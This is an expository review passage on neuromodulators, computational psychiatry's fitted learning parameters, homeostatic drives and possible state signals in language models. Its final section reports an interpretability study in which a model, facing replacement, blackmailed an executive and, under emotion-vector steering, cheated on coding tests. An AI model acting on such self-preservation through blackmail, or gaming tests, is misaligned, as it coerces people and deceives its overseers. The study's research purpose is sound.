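The evidence on serotonin comes from only four mice, but it shows a similar combination. Yogesh and Keller (2025), in *Activity in serotonergic axons in visuomotor areas of cortex is modulated*, recorded serotonin axons in the primary visual cortex and in a movement-related part of the cingulate cortex as mice ran on a ball in front of a virtual tunnel. Only the axons in the visual cortex responded to moving stripes. When a mouse started to run, the response was stronger in the cingulate cortex. Changes in blood flow could have contributed to these quick responses.

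Slower changes in activity were more similar between the two areas. In both, activity followed pupil size, a common measure of arousal, more closely than it followed running speed. It was also higher after periods in which a small movement had produced a large change in the scene. Activity in the axons within an area was so strongly correlated that Yogesh and Keller could not tell whether branches belonged to the same axon or to different ones.

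This suggests that the answer may depend on timescale, with the quick part of a signal differing between regions and the slow part reaching them all. That would fit a global state signal, since such signals characteristically change slowly. But the pattern may not hold generally. In the locus coeruleus, the quick response to the go cue was almost universal, while the background firing that preceded ignored cues varied from the top of the nucleus to the bottom.

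### The case for a shared signal

The strongest support for broadcasting comes from recordings across wide areas of cortex. Collins, Francis and colleagues (2023), in *Cholinergic and noradrenergic axonal activity contains a behavioral-state signal that is coordinated*, imaged acetylcholine and noradrenaline axons in awake mice at points up to 4 millimetres apart, a large distance in a mouse's brain. Activity in both sets of axons tracked pupil size and rose when the mouse moved its whiskers or ran. Bouchard and colleagues found that, before each trial, dopamine release was correlated between the two striatal regions and between the prefrontal cortex and amygdala, but not across these pairs. A cue that predicted reward then raised the correlation between several other pairs of regions, as if they temporarily shared an input.

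Neurons that look nearly independent one at a time can still deliver almost the same signal everywhere if each region averages over many of them. Suppose any two neurons in a system have a correlation of only 0.1, and two regions each receive axons from 100 neurons, with none in common. The averages of the two groups then have a correlation of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) = 0.92, because averaging cancels most of the fluctuations private to each neuron and keeps the shared ones.

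The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that differences between neurons are unrelated to where they project. Averaging cancels noise that is independent between neurons, but if the neurons that follow prediction errors tend to project to the cortex, as Su and colleagues found, averaging preserves that difference.

Release can also vary over very short distances. *Spatiotemporal Organization of Prefrontal Norepinephrine Influences Neuronal Activity* (2024) compared noradrenaline levels around individual cells in the prefrontal cortex and found an average correlation of 0.55 between sites, which means that the level at one site accounts for about 30% of the variation at another. The true proportion is probably larger, because imaging noise must lower the measured correlation, but local levels also briefly departed from the average of the surrounding tissue.

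Human studies of arousal are often cited in this debate, though they mostly address whether arousal's effects are uniform across the brain. *Arousal modulates functional connectivity through structured and hemispherically asymmetric community architecture* (2026) combined brain scans with pupil measurements and found that arousal changed the connections between regions in seven distinct patterns rather than uniformly. *Evidence for domain-general arousal from semantic and neuroimaging meta-analyses reconciles opposing views* (2025) found one cortical network common to mental tasks, emotion, waking up and sexual arousal, plus a separate pattern for each. A uniform release of noradrenaline onto regions with different receptors could produce either result. Pupil size also doesn't precisely identify the chemical involved, because it correlates with acetylcholine and serotonin as well as noradrenaline.

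The same neurons can affect the brain differently depending on their firing pattern. In *Tonic and burst-like locus coeruleus stimulation distinctly shift network activity* (2024), moderate steady stimulation in mice engaged regions that combine information, while burst-like stimulation favoured sensory processing. A model that includes only the average level of noradrenaline would not capture this difference, whether or not the signal is the same everywhere.

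### What this means for a model with one modulator

If release were uniform, a model with one scalar modulator would be accurate, and it could represent each cell's receptors as a fixed sensitivity to that modulator. This model is still a reasonable approximation for arousal, or for the noradrenaline response to a go cue. It is also adequate for a single region in a simple task, because dopamine in one region may closely follow a single δ.

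If regions weight the same few quantities differently, as Bouchard and colleagues' results suggest, the model is easily corrected by adding a second modulator and giving each region a pair of weights. It remains low-dimensional, and a learning rule that uses several modulators can incorporate it with little change.

Rescaling a single δ cannot reproduce different time horizons, because the horizons can rank the options differently. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 2 now is worth more than a reward of 10 in three steps (2 against 1.25), but at γ = 0.9 it is worth much less (2 against 7.29). Each horizon needs its own stored values and its own prediction error, and the model needs a way to combine their rankings into one choice. Mohebi and colleagues leave open how the brain does this.

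An experimenter who fits a single discount factor γ to a brain that uses several can misread a drug's effect. Suppose choice depends equally on values computed at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. For a reward five steps away, the combined value corresponds to a single γ of 0.79. If a drug raises the weight on the γ = 0.9 values to three quarters, the fitted γ rises to 0.85, although neither discount factor has changed. Serotonin could affect patience in this way without setting a discount factor. Choices about one delay would not reveal the difference, but choices over many delays could, because a change in the mixture alters the shape of the discounting curve as well as its steepness.

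Signals targeted to single cells would matter most for learning, because they could remove much of the noise that comes from giving many units the same reward signal. Little of this evidence suggests targeting that fine. Noradrenaline axons fill large volumes of their target regions, and most of the dopamine recordings average over hundreds of micrometres of tissue, which is too coarse to show whether neighbouring cells receive different error signals.

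## Psychiatric disorders as miscalibrated learning parameters

If slow, widely shared signals help set how a brain learns, some mental illness could come from a signal that has settled at the wrong level. Researchers in computational psychiatry, the study of mental illness through models of learning and choice, claim that some symptoms arise because an otherwise working learner has a parameter value that doesn't suit its surroundings. They test this by fitting parameters such as α, β and γ to the choices of people with and without symptoms.

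Suppose a friend answers 80% of messages but leaves two in a row unanswered, which happens by chance 4% of the time. Someone with a learning rate (α) of 0.1 lowers their estimate of the friend's reply rate from 0.80 to 0.65. Someone with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers it to 0.20 and may conclude that the friendship is over. Both people use the same equation correctly, but the second person's learning rate would better suit a friend whose behavior changes often.

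### A wrong setting, a missing part or a different past

A learner can also overreact because part of it is missing. Payam Piray and Nathaniel Daw modelled anxiety this way in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* (2021). Their healthy learner estimates both noise and volatility, which are competing explanations for each surprise. Without the noise estimate, the learner treats every surprise as a sign of change, so its α rises when outcomes become noisier, when it should fall. The damaged model reproduced an earlier finding, from 122 people, that anxious people switch more often after a loss. Lowering α by a fixed amount wouldn't repair the model, because α would still rise with noise.

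Another possibility is that the learner works properly but is adapted to an earlier environment. A child whose parents' moods changed daily would have been right to learn quickly from each outcome. In a calmer adult life, the same person's learning rate would seem too high until they had enough experience to readjust.

| Learner | Learning rate at first | When outcomes become noisier | After long experience |
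|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter set wrongly | Too high | Falls, but not enough | Still too high |
| Noise estimate missing | Depends on the task | Rises | Still rises with noise |
| Well set for a changeable childhood | Too high | Falls | Reaches the right level |

Most experiments can't separate these cases. They last a few hundred trials at most, and many vary volatility without varying noise.

### Anxiety and changing odds

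The best-known result comes from *Anxious individuals have difficulty learning the causal statistics of aversive environments* (Browning, Behrens and colleagues, 2015). The 30 participants, who were not patients, varied widely in trait anxiety, the lasting tendency to feel anxious. On each trial they chose between two shapes, one of which would deliver a painful electric shock. In a stable block, the same shape was linked to the shock on 75% of trials. In a volatile block, the riskier shape was linked to it on 80% of trials, but the shapes swapped roles every 20 trials.

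On average, people learned faster in the volatile block, as they should. The more anxious they were, the less their learning rate differed between the two blocks (r = −0.42). The least anxious adjusted about as much as an ideal learner would. Anxiety had no significant relation to the average learning rate, so the miscalibrated parameter seemed to be the effect of volatility on α, rather than α itself. The pupils of anxious participants also responded less to volatility. Browning and colleagues suggest that noradrenaline may be involved, though it is not the only influence on pupil size.

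A correlation of −0.42 in 30 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.07 to −0.68. The trait anxiety questionnaire also measures depression to a large extent. Gagne, Zika and colleagues addressed both problems in *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* (2020). They tested 86 people, including 20 with major depression and 12 with generalised anxiety disorder, on shock and money versions of the task. They calculated three scores for each person from 128 questionnaire items: one for symptoms that anxiety and depression share, one for symptoms specific to anxiety, and one for symptoms specific to depression.

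Only the shared score predicted poorer adjustment. In the model's units, the average person raised α by 0.16 in the volatile block, and each additional standard deviation on the shared score reduced that increase by 0.18. Someone one standard deviation above the average would therefore hardly adjust α. The pattern was the same for shocks and money, and was strongest after outcomes that were better than expected.

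An online experiment with 147 people gave a similar reduction of 0.16 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.32). But the group as a whole did not reliably show the usual adjustment that symptoms are supposed to disrupt, which is faster learning in the volatile block.

Larger samples have given the idea less support. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) asked 2,532 people online to move a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. They independently varied the volatility of the bird's movements and the noise added by the wind. They could measure α without fitting a model of choice, by dividing the distance people moved the bucket after each miss by the distance they had missed by.

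Symptoms of anxiety and depression had no detectable relation to how much people adjusted α to volatility, but people with more symptoms had a slightly higher α overall. The reported statistics imply a correlation of about 0.07, so symptoms accounted for roughly 0.5% of the variation in α between people. In a follow-up with 723 of the participants, α was again higher in people with more symptoms, though the relation was clear only when they were trying to avoid losses.

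Fang and Piray suggest that earlier studies might have found poor adjustment because people who already learn fast have little room to speed up, since a learning rate can't usefully exceed 1. If volatility should double α, a person at 0.3 can reach 0.6, but a person at 0.7 can only reach 1. Researchers using a task that varies only volatility could then mistake a high α for a failure to adjust. Browning and colleagues found no link between anxiety and average α, which counts against this explanation, but their sample of 30 people was too small to rule out a moderate link.

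The bird task also tested for a missing noise estimate. In 349 people, α rose with noise instead of falling. They had more symptoms of anxiety and depression than the 315 people whose α fell with volatility, but an overall comparison of these two groups and the group with normal adjustment found no significant difference. More than half of the sample fitted none of the three groups. Across the whole sample, symptoms were unrelated to how α responded to noise, so the evidence for this kind of damage is weak.

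Other experiments that varied noise have produced conflicting results. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* (McCoy and Lawson, 2025) found that, among 80 people, those with more anxious traits switched more after losses when noise increased. In a preregistered replication with 160 people, anxious traits instead affected how often people stayed with an option after a win, and the effect depended on both noise and volatility. *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty* (2026) predicted that anxious people would learn faster from punishment, but found that they learned faster from reward.

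*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, a 2025 review, sorts the literature into studies that find an altered learning rate in anxiety, studies that find trouble adjusting it, and studies that find no relation. The evidence for trouble adjusting the learning rate now looks much weaker than it did in 2015. A slightly higher overall learning rate (α) has better support, mainly because that result comes from the largest sample, but the difference is far too small to explain why one person is anxious and another isn't.

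### Depression and learning from bad outcomes

A person who learns faster from bad outcomes than from good ones ends up with estimates that are too low, like the pessimistic learners in the dopamine example. A therapist could encourage this person to pause before changing course after a setback. Someone who enjoys success less might seem equally gloomy but would need help to enjoy good events instead.

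Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, tried to decide between these explanations by combining 27 studies of 3,085 people, of whom 1,242 were patients. The studies used different tasks and models, and no parameter appeared in all of them. Pike and Robinson therefore ran a conventional meta-analysis and also a new kind based on simulation:

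1. Take the model that best fitted each study, with each participant's fitted parameters.
2. Simulate the choices that participant would make on five standard tasks.
3. Fit a common set of models to the simulated choices and compare patients with controls.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the conventional analysis. A positive number means a higher value in patients.

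| Parameter | Studies reporting it | Conventional analysis | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single learning rate | 9 | 0.20 (−0.04 to 0.44) | 0.04 |
| Reward learning rate | 14 | −0.15 (−0.31 to 0.01) | −0.02 |
| Punishment learning rate | 14 | −0.04 (−0.31 to 0.23) | 0.11 |
| Inverse temperature β | 19 | −0.22 (−0.35 to −0.08) | 0.00 |

Which parameter differs between patients and controls depends on the method. In the conventional analysis, patients had a lower β, meaning noisier choices. In the simulation, they learned faster from punishment and had the same β as controls. Pike and Robinson favour the simulation because it uses all 27 studies. But it assumes that parameters fitted to one task predict behaviour on another, and it recovered differences in sensitivity to outcomes less well than other differences. The difference in β was also larger when Pike and Robinson accounted for study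 quality.

The simulation's published interval for the difference in punishment learning rate between patients and controls, 0.107 to 0.108, is far too narrow to be realistic. It probably reflects the millions of simulated results rather than the number of people. If each of the 3,085 people counted once and the studies were otherwise alike, the interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.18. The difference could still be real, but it would be tiny. If the two groups were equal in size, guessing from this parameter alone whether someone was a patient or a control would be right about 52% of the time.

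### Addiction

In addiction, researchers have mostly studied the discount factor γ. People with addictions tend to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. In 2011, James MacKillop and colleagues combined 46 studies and found an average difference from controls of 0.15 standard deviations. The difference rose to 0.58 when they left out large studies that had measured discounting with a few questionnaire items. But in 2017, Michael Amlung and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between discounting and the severity or amount of use.

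Steep discounting fits the definition of a miscalibrated parameter well. A low discount factor (γ) makes sense where promised rewards seldom arrive, but it can be ruinous for someone who risks losing a job by drinking tonight. Steep discounting could also be a consequence of addiction, since withdrawal makes the next few hours matter more than the next year.

David Redish's account of addiction, published in 2004, is about damage to the error signal rather than a wrong setting. Normally δ shrinks to zero as the agent comes to expect a reward, so the value stops growing. Redish proposed that drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine directly, adding an amount D that expectation can't cancel:

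δ = whichever is larger, r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D or D

With α = 0.1 and D = 1, every dose adds at least 0.1 to the value of taking the drug, so a hundred doses add at least 10. The value of a single food reward of 1 levels off at 1. Changing β or γ does not stop the drug's value from growing, and lowering α only slows the growth.

If the account is right, Kamin's blocking effect should disappear with these drugs, because even a fully expected dose still produces a positive δ. In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this prediction by giving rats cocaine and found ordinary blocking, so at least in that experiment, expectation could cancel the drug's error signal.

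The bird task provides some evidence on gambling. Fang and Piray calculated a second symptom score that mainly reflected gambling, with smaller contributions from video games, compulsive buying, alcohol use and unusual experiences. People with higher scores raised α less when volatility increased, and the same relation appeared in the follow-up for both gains and losses. The result is plausible, because a gambler who treats a real change in the odds as bad luck will keep playing. However, the correlations were only about 0.07 and 0.12, and nobody had interviewed the participants to make a diagnosis.

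### Autism

In 2017 Rebecca Lawson and colleagues reported that autistic adults overestimate volatility, or how often the rules of their environment change. About 50 adults, half of them autistic, heard tones that predicted whether a picture would show a face or a house, then judged which it showed. The tones' reliability changed during the task. Non-autistic adults responded more slowly when a picture broke the pattern, but autistic adults slowed less, as if the exceptions surprised them less. In the model fitted to their responses, this resulted from a high estimate of volatility.

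In this account, the person's learning rate may be right for the amount of change they expect, but that expectation is wrong. Fang and Piray's general objection to this type of model could also apply to this evidence. If a model holds noise fixed, a person's unusual estimate of noise can appear in the results as an unusual estimate of volatility.

Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, looks at the teaching instead of the learner. The proposal concerns applied behaviour analysis, a method often used with autistic children in which a teacher rewards chosen responses. Cesarano argues that four features of a reward combine by multiplication:

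- how soon it follows the response
- how much likelier it is after the right response than without it
- how much the child wants it at that moment
- how informative it is, given what the child already expects

If a delay leaves only a tenth of the eligibility trace, doubling the reward raises learning from 10% to 20% of what an ordinary reward would achieve if given promptly. A quick signal such as praise or a token could help more, provided the child has learned that it leads to the reward. This hypothesis makes nine predictions that still need to be tested, and it doesn't depend on autistic children having a miscalibrated learning parameter.

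### How well a fitted parameter describes a person

A parameter can explain a lasting disorder only if it stays fairly stable within a person. Researchers check this by giving the same task twice and correlating the results. By convention, a correlation of 0.7 is acceptable, but many learning parameters fall below that. *Reward‐specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development* (2025) tested adolescents about every nine months and found correlations of 0.11 to 0.48 over the first three sessions, though correlations were higher for later sessions.

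Practice can also change a person's fitted parameters. In the first experiment of *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025), people's fitted sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled between the first session and another three days later, while their learning rate for reward fell. Someone who took the task before and after a treatment could show similar changes even if the treatment did nothing.

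Some tasks give more reliable measures. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* (2026), measures of how healthy volunteers weighed reward against effort correlated above 0.5 between visits, and often above 0.7. The paper also defends lower correlations, since a person may really be more tired or less willing to work on the second visit. That defence is reasonable for a parameter meant to track someone's current state, but less helpful for one meant to explain years of illness.

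Low reliability hides real relations more often than it creates false ones. If α has a reliability of 0.4 and a symptom questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear as about 0.18. The weak results in large samples may therefore understate the truth. But a reliability of 0.4 is far too low for decisions about one person, because someone whose α is one standard deviation above the average today has about a one in three chance of scoring below the average next time.

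Parameters also change from task to task. Some change is expected, because the best α depends on noise and volatility. But a person who learns unusually fast in one task should still learn faster than most people in another. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (2026) tested for this consistency across several reward tasks and found little evidence of it, even though the models recovered most parameters well from simulated data. The parameters also had little relation to anxiety or depression. Pike and Robinson acknowledge that the whole approach has a serious problem if parameters from different tasks are unrelated.

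Another objection is that the same parameter value turns up in many disorders, so it can't explain why one person has panic attacks and another has lost interest in food. Amlung and colleagues reported in 2019 that people with depression, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder all discount delayed rewards steeply on average. Gagne and colleagues' result also concerns symptoms that anxiety and depression share. Many researchers welcome such findings, because the official diagnoses overlap and may not match the underlying causes.

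Finally, if a parameter differs between patients and controls, that doesn't necessarily mean it caused the illness. Depressed people often sleep badly and have trouble concentrating, either of which could make their choices noisier and lower the fitted β. Drugs can also change learning, which is why Gagne and colleagues excluded people taking psychoactive medication. In online studies, careless participants can create false correlations by responding at random in both the task and the questionnaires. Fang and Piray included trick questions, such as whether people buy things for their "future alien friend", to detect these participants.

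Experimenters can control more of these influences in animals. In *Stress, noradrenaline, and realistic prediction of mouse behaviour using reinforcement learning* (2008), Luksys, Sandi and Gerstner fitted α, β and γ to the behaviour of 64 mice that learned to poke their noses into a hole when a light came on. An anxious strain had a lower γ than a calm one. A drug that reduces noradrenaline raised γ in the calm mice on the first day they received it, and lowered β in the anxious ones. The drug's effects suggest that a chemical can shift the parameters. But the strains differ in many genes, so comparing them doesn't show that a low γ makes a mouse anxious.

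Luksys and colleagues also trained a small network to predict each day's parameters from the animal's strain, stress, hunger, drug treatment and recent performance. It explained about 38% of the variation in γ and 28% in β, but only 8% in α, the parameter that most human studies of anxiety rely on.

### Predicting who responds to which treatment

The theory would be clinically useful if doctors could use a parameter to choose between treatments, which is harder than using it to predict who will recover. Suppose two treatments each help half of all patients. If 60% of people with a high α and 40% of people with a low α recover on either treatment, α predicts recovery but doesn't help doctors choose a treatment. If the first treatment instead helps 70% of people with a high α and 30% of people with a low α, and these rates are reversed for the second, choosing treatments by α raises the recovery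 rate from 50% to 70%.

Pike and Robinson suggest using learning rates to adjust doses and to detect early whether a drug is working, and point out that researchers could also measure learning rates in animals during drug development. They did not test any of this. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (2026) notes that researchers need to establish retest reliability before using parameters to follow patients through treatment.

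The evidence so far mostly concerns recovery in general. In 2009 MacKillop and Christopher Kahler reported that heavy drinkers who discounted future rewards steeply lapsed sooner when they tried to stop smoking. This may help doctors identify people who need more support, but it doesn't show what kind of support they need.

In 2020, Yuen-Siang Ang and colleagues studied depressed patients who switched to bupropion, an antidepressant that acts on dopamine and noradrenaline, after the serotonin drug sertraline had failed. Those who improved on bupropion had been more sensitive to reward in a task before treatment began. However, the trial did not randomly assign these patients to bupropion or an alternative when they switched, so the result can't show that doctors should choose between drugs based on reward sensitivity.

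The PReDicT trial (Browning et al., 2021) used the design needed to test such a claim. It randomly assigned 913 people starting an antidepressant either to usual care or to care in which doctors also saw a prediction of whether the drug was working, based on symptom questionnaires and a test of how people recognised emotions in faces. After eight weeks, depression had responded to treatment in about 56% of the guided group and 52% of the usual-care group, a difference that could be due to chance. No comparable trial seems to have chosen treatments using a fitted α, β or γ yet.

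## What global motivational signals imply for the drives of AI agents

Computational psychiatry mostly treats a person's goals as fixed and studies how well the person learns to reach them. But animals' goals change from hour to hour because animals have drives. A drive is an internal state, such as hunger, that changes what an agent values or how hard it pursues what it values. Engineers have built drives into some artificial agents, and researchers have begun to look for similar states in language models, which were not designed to have them.

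### Three things a drive can change

Suppose a robot collects ore and has to keep its battery charged. A low battery could act on it in three ways:

1. It could change what counts as reward, for example by making arrival at the charging dock rewarding when it wasn't before.
2. It could change the weight of each reward, so that a unit of charge counts twice as much as a unit of ore.
3. It could change how the robot learns or chooses, for example by lowering the discount factor γ so that long trips stop being worthwhile.

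The first two alter the reward function, the rule that assigns rewards to events. The third alters only a meta-parameter, but it can change the agent's effective goals just as much. For example, two agents with the same reward function can choose differently between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 after five steps. An agent with γ = 0.8 values the later reward at 3 × 0.8⁵ = 0.98 and takes the immediate one, while an agent with γ = 0.9 values it at 1.77 and waits.

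We can't tell from the choice alone which of the three has changed. An agent with γ = 0.9 would also take the 1 if its weight for the later kind of reward had dropped to 0.3. Removing the delay distinguishes the two cases, because the agent with γ = 0.8 then takes the 3, while the agent with the reduced weight values the 3 at only 0.9 and still takes the 1.

Nobody can predict what an agent will pursue from its reward function alone, because the discount factor γ also matters. A reward of 100 fifty steps away is worth 0.001 at γ = 0.8 and 60.5 at γ = 0.99. A developer who raises γ to make an agent better at long tasks also raises the value of every other distant reward, including any that come from gathering money or access the task doesn't need.

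### Rewards that depend on need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived rewards from bodily needs instead of taking them as given. Their theory describes the animal's internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity the body regulates, such as water or blood sugar. Drive, as *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* summarises it, is the distance between that point and the set point, the state the body needs. An outcome is rewarding if it reduces the drive:

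reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the drive is the square of the distance between an animal's blood sugar and its set point, and a snack raises blood sugar by one unit. If the animal is four units below the set point, the snack reduces the drive from 16 to 9, so the reward is 7. If it is one unit below, the reward is 1. If it is already at the set point, the snack increases the drive from 0 to 1, so the reward is −1.

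Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that seeks these rewards is also keeping its body stable. If D₀ is the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps, the discounted sum of rewards works out as

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can increase its total reward only by keeping future drives small. This result depends on discounting. Suppose one animal's drive goes from 16 to 4 and then to 0, while another's stays at 16 for a step and then drops to 0. Without discounting, both collect a total reward of 16, and the theory gives no reason to eat promptly. With γ = 0.9, the first collects 15.6 and the second 14.4.

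Such a drive also affects learning, because a larger reward produces a larger prediction error. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* argues that this is useful, since an animal short of a nutrient should learn most from places that supply it. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the same definition of reward to artificial agents that learn with deep networks.

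### Reweighting stored values

When rewards depend on need, an agent's stored values go out of date as its needs change. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which rats learned to associate one lever with sweet juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. The experimenters then put the rats into a state that mimicked salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. Under ordinary temporal difference learning, they would have kept avoiding it until they tasted the salt water again, because the lever's stored value would still have reflected the earlier unpleasant taste.

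Millidge and colleagues' solution is to keep a separate value for each type of reward and combine them only when the agent chooses:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

The model learns each V from its own prediction error, and each m is a weight that gives the current strength of one drive. Suppose the salt lever has a stored salt value of 1 and the sugar lever has a stored sugar value of 1. With weights of −1 for salt and 1 for sugar, the levers are worth −1 and 1. If deprivation raises the salt weight to 2, the salt lever is immediately worth 2, without any relearning. As long as the weights stay constant, the model gives the same total values as ordinary temporal difference learning.

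The weights qualify as a global state signal because they are few, change slowly, apply to every stored value, and affect how the agent uses its knowledge.

The method can underestimate a state because its stored values depend on how the agent behaved while learning. Suppose a path forks, with food worth 1 on one side and water worth 1 on the other, and the agent learned by turning at random. Its stored values at the fork are 0.5 for food and 0.5 for water. If it becomes hungry, with a weight of 2 for food and 0 for water, the formula values the fork at 1, although an agent that always turned towards the food would get 2. At the fork, the agent still turns the right way, because the food side is worth more than the water side, but it may not walk to the fork because the estimate is too low.

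Two older explanations of the rats' behaviour avoid or reduce this kind of error. In one, the agent plans ahead with a model of its surroundings, which takes more computation. In the other, it stores a successor representation, a table of how often each place leads to each other place, which takes more memory. For the 6-by-6 grid on which Millidge and colleagues illustrated their model, this table has 1,296 entries, while three sets of values have 108. They also point out that fruit flies, which have no cortex to plan with, adjust their behaviour to their needs through dopamine neurons.

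The model predicts that dopamine neurons should differ in the type of reward they respond to, in addition to the differences other experiments have found. Millidge and colleagues tested this on recordings from a monkey that saw pictures predicting different amounts of juice or banana. Some neurons responded most to pictures that predicted banana and others to those that predicted juice, with a gradient between them. They call the test preliminary because the dataset, the only suitable published one they knew of, contained 19 neurons from one animal.

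### A hardwired source of drives

In animals, the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that monitors the body's needs, helps set the weights. Steven Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) builds a general account of motivation around such regions. It divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In this account, the learning subsystem starts without useful knowledge and acquires it during life. The genome builds the steering subsystem, which sends the learning subsystem an overall reward signal and many narrower teaching signals. For example, after a blow to the head, one of these teaching signals would train a predictor that should have triggered a flinch a second earlier.

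Byrnes concludes that anyone building an AI along these lines would have to design its steering subsystem themselves. He thinks that human kindness depends on particular innate circuits, and that an AI without equivalent ones could be highly capable but care about nobody.

Beren Millidge, first author on *Reward Bases*, disputed the need for such circuits in the essay *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). An agent that learns to predict its own rewards bases those predictions on its representation of the situation. Its representation of someone else's pain resembles its representation of its own pain, so it will predict low reward in both cases. Millidge therefore expects some empathy to arise from ordinary generalisation.

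However, learning should gradually remove the effect. Each time the agent sees someone else get hurt and feels no pain itself, it learns from the prediction error to separate the two cases. With a learning rate of 0.1, an initial value of −1 for another's pain would shrink to −0.35 after ten such experiences. For the effect to last, something would have to keep correcting this value, and innate circuits like those Byrnes describes are one possibility. Byrnes has since withdrawn many of the anatomical details in his early work, so his account is more useful as a claim about which parts of a mind are learned than as a description of how the brain is connected.

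Today's language models have no steering subsystem in this sense. Developers use rewards during training, but a model's weights are usually fixed after release, and no separate part of it monitors needs while it runs.

### Candidates in language models

Several other things about a language model could play the part of a neuromodulator.

| Candidate | How much information | How far it reaches | How long it lasts |
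|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | One number | Only the final choice of each word | Usually a whole response |
| Reasoning effort | One of a few levels | The whole response | Usually a whole response |
| System prompt | Up to thousands of words | Every later word | The conversation |
| Activation steering | One strength, for a fixed direction | The steered layers and those after them | As long as someone applies it |
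| Emotion-like representations | Many directions | Later layers | Often only a phrase |

Sampling temperature is the closest match to a parameter in Doya's theory, because it is 1/β in the same softmax rule. It is applied after the network has finished its calculation, so it doesn't change how the model processes a text, but it can still greatly affect an agent's behavior. Suppose that at each step of a task, an agent chooses between a safe action and a harmful one that begin with different words, and the harmful one has a 2% chance at a temperature of 1. Over 100 independent steps, the agent has an 87% chance of taking the harmful action at least once. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance falls to 0.04% per step and 4% over 100 steps.

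Reasoning-effort settings control how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers. In gpt-oss, the open models OpenAI released in 2025, a line in the system prompt sets the effort to low, medium or high. The setting resembles vigour, which Niv and colleagues tied to tonic dopamine, because it determines how much effort goes into a task. However, a model on high effort takes longer, whereas a vigorous rat works faster.

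A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. It influences the whole conversation, but most system prompts consist largely of specific information, such as a shop's refund policy. A single instruction to be cautious would be closer to a state signal. Activation steering is closer still, since one number, the strength of the added vector, affects all later processing. But the researcher supplies that signal, so steering shows how a model would respond to a state without showing that the model ever enters one on its own.

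### Emotion-like representations

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for states that arise inside a model on their own. The team, from Anthropic's interpretability group, studied the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

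The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as its wording. When a user reported taking a painkiller and feeling great, changing the reported dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the activation of the "terrified" vector in the later layers.

The causal tests used steering, which means adding an emotion vector to the model's activations or subtracting one. In one scenario, the model acted as a company's email assistant and learned that another system would replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The steered runs used a vector at 5% of the typical size of the model's activations.

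| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

A second experiment gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. The model cheated, by passing the tests without solving the problem, in about 5% of runs when steered strongly away from "desperate" and in about 70% when steered strongly towards it. In one example transcript with steering towards "desperate", the model's writing stayed calm and methodical as it cheated, with no sign of desperation.

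Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so neither a general disturbance of the network nor a simple difference between good and bad mood explains these results. Weak steering towards anger raised the blackmail rate, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

The vectors also affect what the model prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and ranked the activities with Elo scores, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". However, the team added the vector only to the words describing that activity. This is more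 like changing the value of one option than creating a drive, which would affect all the options.

These states differ from neuromodulators most in how long they last. The emotion vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and they respond to a user's or a fictional character's emotions as readily as to the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a detector for emotions that a speaker sustains throughout a conversation, but although it worked on held-out examples from its training set, it detected little emotional content in ordinary documents. They suggest that the architecture is responsible, because brains need recurrent activity and neuromodulators to maintain a state, while a language model can rebuild the state from earlier text whenever it becomes relevant.

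In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to calling these states functional emotions. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's vectors change the model's output as any other feature of the context does, without reorganising how the model works.

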